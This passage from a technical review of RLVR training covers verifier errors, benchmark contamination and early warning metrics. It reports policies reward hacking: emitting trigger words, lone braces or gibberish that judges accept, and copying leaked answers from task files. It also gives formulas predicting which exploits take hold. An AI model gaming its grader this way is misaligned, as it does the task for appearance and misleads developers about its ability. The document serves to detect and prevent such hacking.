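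Egashira and colleagues produced this effect with decimal arithmetic, where they could compute the true reward. They made the verifier accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy leveled off below the clean run's.

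To explain the difference, they defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers usually faded away when the value was negative, but could spread along with correct reasoning when it was positive.

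A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, and training plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only the answers on one side of the right number. This lowered the initial false accept rate but made the final models worse, probably because they learned to miss consistently in one direction.

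Evidence from more realistic judges supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge of medical answers with 10.3% false accepts and 6.8% false rejects, which gives a J of 0.83. But during training, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%.

Their review allows a rough comparison by type of error:

| Type of error | Usual outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
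| Random flips | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | 72.0% on a math test with 40% of questions flipped, 75.9% without |
| False rejects by a rule-based checker | Slower learning and a somewhat lower final score | 51.8, against 54.5 after repair |
| Wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes | Loss grows with the share of wrong references | 9.0 points lost when all were wrong |
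| False accepts that the policy does not exploit | Inflated reward, little change in accuracy | Reward up 8.4 points, accuracy gap of 0.2 |
| False accepts that fit with correct work | Plateau | 64.3% with "Certainly", 85.6% clean |
| False accepts that replace correct work | Collapse | 0.6% with "python", 85.6% clean |

The studies used different tasks and budgets, so the table shows what tends to happen but not how much damage to expect. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

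The fourth row comes from Zhang's experiment with weak MBPP tests, which suggests that repeatable false accepts are not always fatal. A wrong program that passed the tests once would pass them every time, but the share of such programs did not grow during training. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and they looked like ordinary mistakes on particular tasks rather than a trick that would work across tasks. The experiment covered models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a few hundred steps, so a larger model might still find something to exploit.

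### How reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a false accept does real damage. Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, then:

correctness = p × (1 − q)

Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up by 10 points, but correctness falls from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls when the loss from a rising q exceeds the gain from a rising p:

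p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The starting value of q strongly affects whether correctness improves. In a simple simulated decision problem, correctness improved throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5. These values are specific to the simulation, but the 0.3 case shows that correctness can improve at first and then decline without any change to the verifier.

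Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that would pass and 40% wrong answers that would fail. If its first answers matched that mix, the false accept rate was 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and J was 0.57. Under the tolerance condition, the model should therefore have learned the rule, but after reinforcement learning 99.4% of its test answers passed the verifier and only 2.2% were correct.

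The researchers prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A run in which every accepted answer is right can have the same verdicts, and therefore the same rewards, gradients and logs, as a run in which some are wrong. Someone has to check accepted answers by other means. When the researchers checked a quarter of them and used the labels to correct the updates, the model ended with 95.2% of its answers correct. Other tasks may need more checking, because the hints in this experiment made cheating unusually easy and the audit labels were accurate.

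### How often an exploit appears and how strongly training rewards it

Whether a known exploit takes over depends partly on how often the policy produces it. Take one that appears in 0.1% of rollouts, in a run with 256 rollouts per step and 400 steps:

256 × 400 × 0.001 = 102,400 × 0.001 ≈ 102 appearances

This is about one appearance every four steps. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, provide a way to judge whether that is a lot. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math against seven different judges. Some of the judges accepted junk answers such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of junk, they measured before training how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it, and then calculated its exposure:

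exposure = rollouts per step × frequency × acceptance rate

An exploit's exposure is the number of rewards it is expected to earn per step at the start of a run. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of them. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, and the exploits that took hold had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand.

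Even if the judge always accepts it, the exploit in the example has an exposure of only 0.26. At that rate it would need about 900 steps to collect 234 rewards, so a 400-step run would probably end first. A run as long as R1-Zero's would reach that number, since the same exploit would appear about 5,300 times. An audit result that is good enough for a small run may therefore be too weak for a large one.

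These thresholds are rough. The model rarely produced junk on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to do so at chosen rates. Some exploits with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 also took over later in a run, after another exploit had spread.

The exploit's effect also depends on the size of each update. GRPO gives a lone accepted answer in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1.0 when half the group passes. If all 102 appearances of the exploit were alone in their groups, they would move the policy about as much as 400 accepted answers in half-solved groups. On tasks the policy can't otherwise solve, nearly every appearance would be alone, because there is a 98.5% chance that none of the other 15 rollouts contains the exploit.

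Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in task difficulty. In seven pairs, an exploit spread on the hard tasks but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread on easy tasks. An exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers, and on easy tasks most of those answers already pass.

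### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers seem to give opposite advice. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that inexpensive judges could train models nearly as well as the best judge they tried. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that noisy data caused large performance losses, which improved algorithms did not repair.

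| | *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Medical, legal and financial questions graded by rubric | Competition math; turning questions into database queries |
| Source of error | A judge misjudges whether an answer meets a criterion | The stored reference answer is wrong |
| Amount of error | Agreement with leading models (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.83 for two successful cheap judges on hard medical tasks | 10% to 100% of math references; 62% of database queries |
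| Point of comparison | The best judge tried | Corrected references |
| Average loss | 1.0 or 2.7 points, depending on how the cheap judge was chosen | Math: 1.5 points at 10% error, 9.8 at 100%; queries: 5.7 to 12.1 |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the amount of error. Zhu and Kang's main math result comes from training only on wrong reference answers, which nobody would do on purpose. They also showed that at least 16% of the answers in an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong answers were correct, which had made training on wrong answers look less harmful. At 10% error, the loss was 1.5 points, not far from the results for random noise. Their database result is more worrying for ordinary practice, because the 62% error rate came from human mistakes in a widely used dataset.

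The effect of verifier error also depends on its kind. A wrong reference makes the verifier reject the right answer and accept a particular wrong one, so J is negative for that question even if it is high for the whole dataset. Zhu and Kang took their wrong math references from the model's own mistakes, which made them easy for it to reproduce. The model earned 149% more reward on these wrong references than on correct ones. A rubric judge's mistakes are spread over many criteria, so some may cancel out.

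The studies' different points of comparison explain some of the remaining difference. The cheap-judge study did not train any model with a perfect reward or with the expensive judges that graded the final models, so it shows that cheap judges can compete with other judges but does not measure how much accuracy all of them lose. Its estimated savings of 98.8% to 99.7% apply only to the cost of grading.

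These differences don't explain everything. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard medical tasks. Gemma was among the best judges for training, but a Qwen3 8B model trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge ended up worse than before training. Overall agreement clearly doesn't measure something important about the errors. No study has yet compared the two kinds of error on the same tasks with the same model, so the reconciliation is plausible but untested.

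### A rule for starting, fixing or shrinking a run

The most useful quantity for a blocking threshold is the number of rewards that a repeatable false accept would collect over the whole run. A limit of 100 is reasonable, since it is less than half the smallest number that Lyu and colleagues saw before an exploit took hold. It is still a judgment based on one small model, and a developer with better data should replace it. The decision could then go as follows:

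1. Calculate J separately for each type of task, using answers from the model about to be trained. Repair or remove any type for which J is not clearly above zero, along with any task whose reference answer is wrong.
2. If the remaining errors are random, or are false rejects that the policy can avoid, start the run and allow for roughly 1/J times as many steps. When J is below 0.5, it will often be cheaper to repair the verifier than to pay for the extra training.
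3. Sample about 4,000 rollouts, mostly on hard tasks, and group the false accepts by what they have in common. A sample of this size has about a 98% chance of containing an exploit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts. Multiply each pattern's frequency by its acceptance rate and by the total number of rollouts planned.
4. If any pattern would collect more than 100 rewards, fix the verifier before starting. One added check may be enough. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to overwhelm a judge with strings of increasingly complex code, and a check on style stopped it.
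5. If a fix isn't possible, shrink the run until the expected number is below 100. The developer can cut the number of steps or remove tasks that the policy almost never solves, where a lone exploit gets the largest advantage.
6. Don't start a full-scale run without a budget for trusted re-scores, because the training record can't show which accepted answers are wrong.

The exploit in the example is almost exactly at the limit for a 400-step run, so it is worth fixing if the repair takes little work. A run as long as R1-Zero's should not start until the exploit is fixed.

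A short pilot run is a sensible next step after the audit, but it can end before a problem appears. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak judge improved on an independent medical test until step 200, so a 100-step pilot would have missed the decline that followed. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, while a model trained with a stronger judge kept improving.

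Using a trusted verifier to compute the reward on some steps can help, but it doesn't make a bad verifier safe. Egashira and colleagues found that using the true verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the runs that would otherwise have reached a plateau. The run heading for collapse still collapsed, and preventing this took the true verifier on every second step. If a developer can't use a trusted verifier that often, a known exploit that replaces correct work should block the run until someone fixes it.

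## Checking for leaked answers and test questions

Leakage is any route by which test questions, answers or grading details reach the model and inflate its score. An accurate verifier gives no protection, because a leaked answer is usually correct. Three kinds of leak matter for a reinforcement learning run:

- **Test questions in the training data.** The policy practices on questions that the developer also uses as a held-out test.
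- **Memorized test questions.** The starting model saw the test during pretraining, often on web pages that print the solutions too.
- **In-task leaks.** A file, service or message inside the task gives away the answer or shows how the grader works. The GPU-code model that called the reference implementation instead of replacing it was using a leak of this kind.

### How a leak hides a decline

If a share m of the test questions has leaked, then:

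test score = m × accuracy on leaked questions + (1 − m) × accuracy on fresh questions

Suppose half the test questions have leaked. If the model's accuracy falls by 10 points on the other half and stays the same on the leaked half, the test score falls by only 5 points. If accuracy on the leaked half rises by 10 points instead, the score doesn't change.

Something close to this happened in a small experiment in *From Representation to Readout* (2026). Dai, Hu and colleagues put 64 questions from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, in a pool of 640 training prompts and kept 64 others out. After a short GRPO run, accuracy had risen from 14.1% to 17.0% on the leaked questions and fallen from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. Accuracy on all 128 went from about 13.7% to 12.9%, so a team testing on the mixture would have seen almost no change while accuracy on new questions fell by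 a third. The 95% interval for the final gap between the groups is 0.8 to 15.9 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Test questions inflate scores more when they leak before reinforcement learning than during it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found no significant inflation when they added test questions to a short GRPO run. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on test questions with worked answers from a stronger model, its average score on six benchmarks rose by an extra 8.8 points. About 5 points of that inflation remained after GRPO on clean data. Developers therefore need to check the starting model even when they are sure their reinforcement learning data is clean.

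In-task leaks raise the training reward, and also the held-out score if the test tasks run in the same environment. A trusted re-score usually won't catch them because the copied answer is correct.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to compare every test question with every training prompt. A text search looks for long runs of shared words, and a fuzzy version also finds matches with small edits. A search by meaning uses a language model to turn each question and prompt into a vector, then lists the training prompts closest to each question for someone to read.

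Text searches miss translations and thorough rewordings. Searches by meaning catch more of these, but they also flag problems that merely share a topic, so the results depend on the developer's similarity threshold. Neither method works on data the developer doesn't have, which usually includes the pretraining data of someone else's model. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) want such a search to be part of a minimum standard for reporting results, but they did not run one, partly because they lacked access to training data.

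Comparing lists of dataset names is a much weaker substitute, because a web crawl can pick up the same question from a page with a different name. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for example, argues that its training data is clean because none of its datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of math models.

### Asking the model to finish a test question

A truncated-question test doesn't require access to the training data. The tester shows the model the first part of a test question, lets it continue with its most likely words, and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. The tester also checks whether the continuation contains the right answer, which should be nearly impossible when the question is incomplete.

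Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on Qwen and Llama models. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the question's opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question.

The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

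| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This gap between an old test and a new one is strong evidence that the model had memorized much of MATH-500. Later Qwen models show the same pattern. When Tu and colleagues revealed 80% of each question, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing factual questions outside math, so a general ability to complete questions probably doesn't explain the result.

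A comparison model is essential because some question endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions exactly.

A high completion rate is good evidence of a leak, but a low rate doesn't prove that the benchmark hasn't leaked. The model may have memorized an answer from a reworded or translated version of a question without being able to reproduce the original wording. The completion check is also poorly suited to detecting questions that leaked during reinforcement learning, because GRPO trains the model on its own answers rather than on the text of the question.

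### A control run with random or wrong rewards

If the score rises when the reward contains no information about correctness, that can't be evidence that the model learned from correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every answer a 50% chance of earning a reward, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding it only for matching wrong answers added 24.1 points. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

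Random rewards ought to cancel out, since every token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Clipping upsets this balance, because it blocks updates that would push a token further outside its range but not those that pull it back in. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a clipping range of 20%:

upper limit = 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02

No probability can exceed 1, so a token that is already very likely never reaches its upper limit, and only the upward pull remains. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pulled either way. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

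Wu and colleagues think it was mostly memorized answers, though this is disputed. To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in Qwen's training data. They used it to produce 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with 1 to 20 calculation steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once on 5-step problems and once on 10-step problems, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. Because the answers were long decimals, they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that falls as the error grows.

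With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small, unreliable gains on the 5-step problems largely disappeared on the 10-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, performance collapsed.

This rules out the idea that random rewards improve Qwen's math in general, but it doesn't separate contamination from other explanations. Long arithmetic differs from competition math in many ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME allow a closer comparison, because the test has a similar format each year. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, compared with 15.3 from correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models'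 data cutoff, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but smaller gains on the newer questions are what we would expect if contamination were the cause.

### Format, habits and memory

Shao and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that random rewards draw out a useful skill the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Prompting the model to use code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its score.

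The two explanations overlap. Wu and colleagues found that some of Qwen's correct answers to truncated questions also contained code, so the code may sometimes accompany a memorized solution. The baseline provides more convincing evidence that something besides memory contributed. Much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the official chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an online companion to *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training. A badly chosen starting prompt can therefore produce an apparent gain almost as large as the one from random rewards.

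In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the network. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. These results are what one would expect if Qwen was getting better at retrieving answers but worse at modeling language in general.

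The researchers then traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a group of middle layers and built an audit around it. A small classifier checks the network's internal state for signs of memorization. If it finds them, the audit weakens 50 neurons that seem to help retrieve the answer. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, the audit intervened on 79, and 19 of the answers became wrong again. It never intervened on the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

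The 19 reversals are decent evidence that some of the gains depended on memory, but they account for only 15% of the newly correct answers. Yan and colleagues say the memory is partly spread over other layers, which could explain why the rest survived. They also counted every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. One of their two main "contaminated" benchmarks was MinervaMath, where Wu and colleagues' truncated-question test had found almost no memorization. Either the truncated-question test missed the leak or something else improved the answers.

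Yan and colleagues found that Qwen improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which they treated as uncontaminated, and that it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and existing skill. Contamination therefore seems to explain much of Qwen's results on MATH-500, but probably not all of them.

The size of the effect matters more than its cause for deciding whether to pause. If useless rewards can raise a score by 21.4 points, an evidence gate that requires a 15-point gain would let a worthless run continue. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward runs as a diagnostic control, and a developer could base the gate on how far the real run exceeds the control. In the MATH-500 experiment, the real run exceeded it by 7.7 points.

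The control run can be shorter than the real one. Most of the spurious rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments produced large gains within 50 steps, although random rewards took more than 100 steps on a smaller model. A control with random rewards can hardly detect test questions in the training data or in-task leaks, because random rewards don't favor rollouts that use the leaked answer. It can also miss memorized questions if the model is unlikely to produce the answers without help.

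### Tests newer than the model

A test written after the model's data cutoff is the best protection against memorized questions. The cutoff has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and the collection of reinforcement learning tasks. New tests may still reuse old problems, and many have too few questions for a clean result on the truncated-question check to prove much.

New and old tests also differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the new one doesn't prove that the old one leaked. Running both on the same series of checkpoints is more informative. If the old score holds steady while the new one falls, the developer should suspect that a leak is hiding a decline. The evidence gate should use the newer test, but the old one can stay on the dashboard as a measure of memorization.

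Tu and colleagues reassessed published gains from RLVR using truncated questions and matched evaluation settings. They concluded that several widely cited gaps between trained models and their base models shrink substantially or disappear. In their view, RLVR still works, but claims of better reasoning should remain provisional until they pass these checks.

Open-RS3-1.5B had a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7%, but scored 30.9% in a standardized evaluation. DAPO-Qwen-32B's score rose slightly, from 50.0% to 51.6%. Differences in sampling, prompts and dataset versions can produce such changes, so they don't measure how much contamination inflated the original results.

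### Detectors for models that have had reinforcement learning

A developer may start from a model that someone else has already trained with reinforcement learning on unknown data. Older leak detectors, which look for text to which the model gives an unusually high probability, work poorly on such a model because RLVR doesn't train it to reproduce a reference solution. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, a detector of this type reached 0.908 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the leaked questions and solutions, but only 0.494 after RLVR. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with GRPO on clean data also made contamination from earlier fine-tuning harder to detect with all ten methods they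 tried.

Newer detectors look for answers that have become unusually rigid:

- **Self-Critique** comes from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. The tester asks for an answer, shows it to the model and asks for a different solution. If the model's uncertainty follows nearly the same pattern in both answers, the question probably leaked. The average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another.
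- **Min-kNN Distance** comes from Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. The tester samples 32 answers to a question and measures how many edits would turn each one into its nearest neighbor. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests a leak. The average AUC over eight models was 0.70.
- **LaRA**, from *LaRA* (2026), looks for similar changes in the model's internal representations, so it requires access to the weights.

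*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that takes more compute and uses reinforcement learning to draw out memorized text. The method rewards the model for reconstructing a suspect passage, then measures how closely the model's new outputs match it.

Results do not transfer reliably between studies. Self-Critique had an average AUC of only 0.51 when Zhang and colleagues tested it, even though half of their models came from a setup copied from Tao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' results for their own detector may be confounded. For the four public models, the leaked questions came from the models' training sets and the clean ones from other sources, so the detector may partly have measured differences in difficulty or style. But its average AUC was still about 0.68 on the four models for which both sets of questions came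 from the same source.

An AUC of 0.70 is too low to establish that any single question leaked. If the scores for leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of clean questions catches only about 30% of leaked ones. Comparing a whole benchmark with a fresh one of similar difficulty makes more sense. For its own reinforcement learning data, a developer should instead rely on searches for overlap with test questions. These searches should match meaning as well as wording, because the effect of practicing a question apparently carries over to reworded versions. Min-kNN Distance worked almost as well after Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the training questions.

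### Reviewing what each task exposes

None of these checks is designed to find an answer that the policy can look up while it works. For that, someone has to open the task with the same permissions as the policy and list everything within reach:

- **Files:** answer keys, hidden tests, saved outputs from earlier runs, and version histories that contain the real fix for a bug.
- **Services:** web search that can find published solutions, and shared storage where one rollout can leave notes for another.
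- **Messages:** errors or test reports that print the expected value.
- **The grader:** any program, setting or log that the policy can read or change.

Two experiments can supplement the list. The first removes the question but leaves the rest of the environment intact. If the model still earns more reward than it would by guessing, it has found the answer somewhere else. The second puts a unique, meaningless string in every file that contains an answer, then searches the rollouts and tool outputs for it. A match means the policy has opened a file it should not have been able to reach.

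Both checks can miss leaks. A policy may need the question to identify which answer to look for, and the marker won't appear if the policy runs or copies a file without displaying it. It helps to have a strong model search for shortcuts as well, since a weaker one missed many in Rajan's audit. The policy may get better at finding leaked answers during training, so the marker search should continue throughout the run.

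The safest repair is to keep the answers and the grader on a separate machine and send back only the reward. If that isn't possible, the limit of 100 expected rewards for a repeatable false accept is also sensible for an in-task leak, because the policy can learn to copy answers just as it learns any other exploit.

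## Early warning signs during a run

Some metrics in a training log come from grading answers, so they can show directly that the model has got worse. Others describe the training process, such as how varied the answers are or how far the model has moved from its starting point, and a change in these may or may not be harmful. They take little extra computing time, though, because the training software can calculate most of them at every step from rollouts it already has. A held-out test takes more, so developers run it less often.

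The table ranks eight measures by how directly a worsening in each one indicates harm. The order is a judgment, since no study appears to have compared all eight on the same runs.

| Rank | Measure | Worrying movement | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out accuracy | Falls | The test cuts off longer answers |
| 2 | Gap between training reward and trusted re-score | Widens | The re-scorer makes new mistakes |
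| 3 | Success within k tries | Falls | The policy settles on its best approach |
| 4 | Truncation rate | Rises | Harder tasks need longer answers |
| 5 | Share of groups with identical rewards | Rises | The policy has mastered the tasks |
| 6 | Response length | Jumps, or climbs without better accuracy | Longer reasoning helps |
| 7 | Entropy | Falls toward zero, or shoots up | The policy becomes surer of right answers |
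| 8 | KL divergence from the starting model | Jumps | Useful learning also moves the model |

Format validity and instruction following belong near the top as well, but they need tests of their own.

### Held-out accuracy and success within k tries

Held-out accuracy is the share of graded answers that are correct. On a small test, sampling several answers to each question helps. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) averaged over 16 answers per question in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

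Their experiments also show why the training reward can't replace this measure. They trained models on math problems after replacing a share of the reference answers with wrong ones. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward curves stayed close together whether none or 90% of the references were wrong, but results on new problems got worse once half the references were wrong. The model was apparently memorizing the reference answers, including the wrong ones.

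How quickly the reward levels off was more informative. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. With only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, after gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55, after gaining 10.8. A developer can't compute the saturation step until the run ends, because it depends on the maximum, but can see during the run that the reward is close to 1 after 55 steps. The developer should then check whether held-out accuracy has kept up.

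Comparing reward between runs is even less useful. In *CircuitLens* (2026), which tests ways of choosing training problems, the correlation between training reward and later test accuracy was −0.18 across all runs. The selection with the lowest final reward, 0.265, produced the best score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Part of the reason is surely that some selections contained harder problems, so the result is weak evidence of how reward and accuracy move within one run.

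Success within k tries, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so the usual method draws a larger number n, counts the c right ones, and computes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 16 answers are right, accuracy on a single try is 12.5%, and the chance of success within four tries is 1 − C(14, 4)/C(16, 4) = 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

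Accuracy on the first try and success within many tries can move in opposite directions. In Verma's runs, reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy by about two points and lowered success within 64 tries by about three. That is a small improvement for a product that shows users one answer, but a bad sign for a developer who plans more reinforcement learning, because it can only reinforce right answers that the policy still sometimes produces.

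### The gap between reward and a trusted re-score

For a sample of rollouts, the gap is:

gap = average training reward − average trusted score

When every score is 0 or 1, this gap equals the share of rollouts that the verifier falsely accepts minus the share that it falsely rejects. The two errors can cancel, so it is better to log the two shares separately. For example, a verifier that falsely accepts 10% of rollouts and falsely rejects another 10% has a gap of zero. A rule-based checker that rejects many right answers will start with a negative gap, so the change since the start of the run is more informative than the level.

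The best demonstration of this measure comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on math with several verifiers. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the model answer them, and graded the answers with GPT-4o. In most of their verifiers, a rule-based checker graded each answer, and a small language model then rechecked the ones the checker had rejected.

The researchers had fine-tuned one of these small models, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, for the job. Before it was used in training, it looked better than the model they had started from. On labeled answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

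At around iteration 450, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged but the GPT-4o score did not. Toward the end of the run, the GPT-4o score dropped steeply, held-out accuracy fell, and training collapsed. With the original small model, or with the rule-based checker alone, the reward and the GPT-4o score stayed close throughout. The gap with the fine-tuned verifier appeared before the worst of the damage, so a developer could have used it as an early warning.

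The labeled test did not reveal this because its answers came from other models that were trying to solve the problems. The policy learned to submit answers that no such model would, mostly a single character such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The verifier's accuracy on ordinary wrong answers did not predict whether it would accept these.

Testing with hostile inputs would have helped somewhat. When Huang and colleagues later tried such inputs, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of empty symbols and 35.0% of answers with a misleading opening phrase. The original model accepted 23.6% and 21.7%, and it accepted more gibberish than the fine-tuned one (20.8% against 10.6%), yet nothing went wrong when it was the verifier. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original model's faults. A stronger policy might find them, so a run without problems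 under a weak policy doesn't show that the verifier is reliable.

Another run used xVerify-3B-Ia for the reward. This verifier gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it had accepted about 1% or less of the attacks in the six main categories. The reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score throughout.

The gap can widen without the model getting worse, as Zhang's experiment with weak MBPP tests showed. If the re-score is still rising as the gap widens, the policy is probably learning both the task and the exploit, but if the re-score is falling, the model is already getting worse.

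### Predicting when hacking takes over

A developer who knows roughly when hacking is likely to start can schedule more re-scores around that point. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. The paper uses 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, covering 33 combinations of model size, task order, number of rollouts and learning rate. The environments contained two loopholes that software could detect, so the researchers knew the hacking rate at every step.

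The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset of hacking. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway mark than models that rarely hacked. Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings, and changing the task order, the learning rate or the number of rollouts moved the onset even when the starting model was the same. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, whose exposure measure predicted which of several exploits would take hold first in a given run.

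Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each training problem: that a rollout will be correct, that it will hack, and that it will do neither. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick the problems that the planned run would use at this step.
2. Draw a set of imaginary rollouts from their probabilities.
3. Adjust the probabilities, including those of other problems, according to rules fitted on earlier real runs.

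The third step lets a hack that succeeds on one problem spread to others. Because the draws are random, the researchers simulated each planned run 100 times to get a range of onset steps.

They fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight unseen setups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Predicting the median onset of five real runs from five others of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%. Identical settings evidently produce very different onsets, so the comparison reflects the variation between runs as much as the simulator's accuracy.

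The most practical use of simulation is probably choosing the order of tasks. Deng and colleagues screened many orders in simulation, found some that allowed 96.6% more training before reward hacking became dominant, and confirmed this with real runs. Ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, as did sampling more rollouts per problem.

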